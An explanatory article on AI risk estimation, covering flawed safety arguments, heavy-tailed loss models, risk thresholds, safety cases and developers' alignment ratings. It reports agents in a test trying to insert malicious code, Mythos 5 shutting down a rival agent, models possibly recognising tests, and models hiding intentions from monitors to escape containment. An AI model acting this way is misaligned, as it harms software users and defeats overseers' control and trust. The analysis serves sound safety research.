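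One of their examples is a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found an actual flaw. The report had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth if it hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion, so the report appears to have been right that the risk was below its limit, even though its argument was flawed.

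AI developers have also based risk assessments on false assumptions. According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, some traffic from Anthropic's outside contractors bypassed its biological safety filters from May 2025 to April 2026, while the company believed the filters were on. Anthropic later searched the some 133 million exchanges, which involved about 50,000 people, and found no clearly worrying use that gave anyone a significant advantage towards a weapon. It still raised its risk assessment, because the earlier one had assumed the filters were working.

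If the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because nearly any other value is higher. With an estimate of 50%, an error could just as well mean that the risk is lower. However, nobody knows P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, so a critic can inflate any small estimate by choosing a large value for it. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate, and suggest asking how low it would have to be for the overall risk to be acceptable. A vendor who tolerates a one-in-a-million risk, and gives its analysis a 1% chance of being wrong, needs a reason to believe that the risk would be at most one in 10,000 if the analysis is wrong.

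A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. For black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars we can still see. For the migration, the vendor could add an offline backup the agent can't reach. If the test results have a 1% chance of being wrong and the backup has an independent 1% chance of failing, both happen one time in 10,000, and the second term falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. Running a second set of tests in the same faulty simulator would lower it much less.

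### When nobody knows how bad it could get

Past losses can be a poor guide to the size of future ones. If men's heights followed a bell curve, the tallest of 1,000 men would typically be only about five centimetres taller than the tallest of 100. Even for height, *Forecasting extreme outcomes* warns, the curve fits only within two or three standard deviations of the average, and people who rely on it further out underestimate the tallest. Financial losses can depart from it much more. A common model for them is the *Pareto distribution*:

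chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α, for x above m

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 1, a loss at least ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 then add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. The average is also infinite when α is below 1, and it is αm/(α − 1) when α is above 1.

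The table shows what this means for accidents that cost at least $1,000 each. A cap is the most that any accident can cost.

| | α = 2 | α = 1.2 | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Average loss, capped at $1 billion | $2,000 | $5,700 | $14,800 | $75,000 |
| Average loss, capped at $1 trillion | $2,000 | $5,900 | $21,700 | $311,000 |
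| Average loss, no cap | $2,000 | $6,000 | Infinite | Infinite |

With an α of 1.2, the average loss over 100 accidents is typically about $4,000, a third below the true value, because the rare losses that raise the average are usually missing. With an α of 1, the typical average keeps rising as accidents accumulate, from $6,400 after 100 to $11,000 after 10,000 and $15,600 after a million. At each point, past losses look milder than those that follow, although the risk hasn't changed.

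Too few agent accidents with known costs have been recorded to estimate α. α matters little for a single migration, because one company's order history has a limited value. But an agent that slips malicious code into software used by thousands of companies, as agents tried to do in AISI's test, could do damage with no obvious limit.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a process can give a forecaster a heavy tail even if the process itself doesn't have one. Suppose a forecaster has ten measurements from a bell curve and estimates its spread from them. If she treats that estimate as exact, a result six standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in a billion. If she allows for the estimate being too low, the chance is about one in 7,000. More measurements shrink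 this tail, but they never make it as thin as the bell curve's.

Weitzman combined such tails with potentially unlimited damage and the assumption that a lost dollar hurts more the poorer people become. Under certain conditions, the expected loss to society is then infinite, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. He advised economists to admit that their estimates may be arbitrarily inaccurate, depending on how they model extreme damage and where they cut off the tail. He didn't conclude that societies should spend everything they have on prevention. Devanney, who quotes the advice in *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong*, objects that it is a polite way of calling the estimates useless.

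Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman was right about the importance of choosing a distribution, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. An infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and unlimited exposure, so capping the possible damage makes the expected loss finite. A cap helps less with estimating that loss, because the forecaster has to choose the cap. In the last column of the table, moving it from $1 billion to $1 trillion quadruples the average loss, and no accident record could show which cap is right.

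### Deciding with poor numbers

Some researchers would act on expected harm anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of danger without large trials to support them. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgment. The paper argues that they have no alternative when they must choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. A poor estimate can also be good enough for the decision, as with the $2 checks.

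This approach is open to abuse, because anyone can demand almost any precaution by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one such figure, but it is a personal judgment that no test record can confirm, and others would give a very different one. If the damage has a heavy tail, the expected harm also depends on the maximum damage assumed, so two people who agree on every observed accident can still reach opposite decisions.

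Another approach is to set a *risk threshold*, a maximum tolerable probability for each level of severity. A regulator might accept a vendor causing a $1 million loss once in 100 years and a $1 billion loss once in a million years. The second limit is stricter even in expected harm, allowing $1,000 a year rather than $10,000. A threshold doesn't require anyone to average over an unlimited tail of possible losses, and people can debate it before they know whose product it will stop.

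*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries use risk thresholds. At the time, AI companies seemed to have none. They had based their release limits on what a model could do rather than how likely it was to cause harm. The paper considers using risk thresholds directly, to decide whether to release a model, or indirectly, for instance to help set capability thresholds. Indirect use is more practical because capabilities are easier to measure than tiny probabilities, but someone still has to estimate the risk that goes with each capability.

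Proving compliance with a risk limit is the main difficulty. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. Even then, a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed can put the total risk above the limit. The limit's unit also matters, because a vendor could meet a per-task limit every day and still exceed an annual one as its customers delegate more tasks.

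*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For the migration, the case might claim that the agent can't permanently destroy the orders, because an offline copy exists, the agent has no access to it, and an engineer restored it successfully last week. A critic can check each of those premises, which is much harder to do with a bare claim that the chance of failure is one in a million. Joshua Clymer, in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases led him to the problem of failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

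The same discussion warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. To counter this kind of bias, Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk and another try to demonstrate it, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other's work. A safety case also depends on someone deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, treats a system as "safe enough" if it poses no unacceptable risk.

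Strict limits on AI abilities can be set without estimating the probability of failure. In late 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. If they are right, a low measured rate of misbehaviour would not be enough to show that a system is safe.

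It is hard to choose what to limit. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Capability is also only loosely related to harmful action. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra overstepped less than its weaker predecessor. Whoever sets the limit must also have some view of the risk on either side of it, even if they never write it down.

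None of these approaches is as rigorous for AI as it would be for a nuclear plant. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that reaching that standard could easily take decades, and that companies should adopt rough commitments now and revise them often. He wants critics to ask how often a company updates its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. Frequent revision seems sensible for failures a company can learn from, but it works less well for a catastrophe, which may leave no chance to revise the commitments.

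### What developers state about their own models

Anthropic rates alignment risk in words. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) gives the model "very low alignment risk", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives Claude Fable 5 the same rating. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that in August the company raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The new rating covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. In one test, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Anthropic designed such tests to draw out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in normal work.

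A customer can't calculate expected harm from a risk rating like "very low" unless the developer attaches numbers to it. If "very low" covered everything from one in a million to one in 10,000, a model could become 100 times riskier and keep its rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier "very low" rating, argues that some of Anthropic's reassurance goes further than the company's evidence supports, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

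The argument behind the August rating is at least open to inspection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has noticed. Four claims support this:

- experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely";
- experiments with deliberately adverse training make it "somewhat unlikely";
- the training that these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely";
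- the results of the alignment tests make it "unlikely".

The conclusion is stronger than any one of the four claims supporting it. That can be justified, just as three arguments about black holes are better than one, but only if the claims don't share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

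An outside review can catch some of these problems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who rely only on the report can find a gap in its reasoning, but they could not discover that a filter described as active was switched off. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

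OpenAI has moved towards safety cases. On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but not the use of finished models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists further elements, including written dissents, approval by senior leaders and public disclosure after incidents. In both accounts, the guidelines set out procedures but give no probability of severe failure.

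thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. On acceptable damage, he distinguishes harm that OpenAI could pay for, and does pay for, from harm without a limit. This is close to Nordhaus's condition, since a company can insure against a loss only if somebody can say how large it might be.

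By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses four layers of protection, so that the others can help if one fails.

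Those layers protect much less if they share a weakness, as copies of a model can. A model that hid its intentions from the monitors while it looked for a way out could defeat several layers at once. OpenAI tests containment by having its strongest models try to break out of its training systems. To estimate the chance of all the layers failing together, it would also have to record how often an attempt that gets past one layer gets past the rest.
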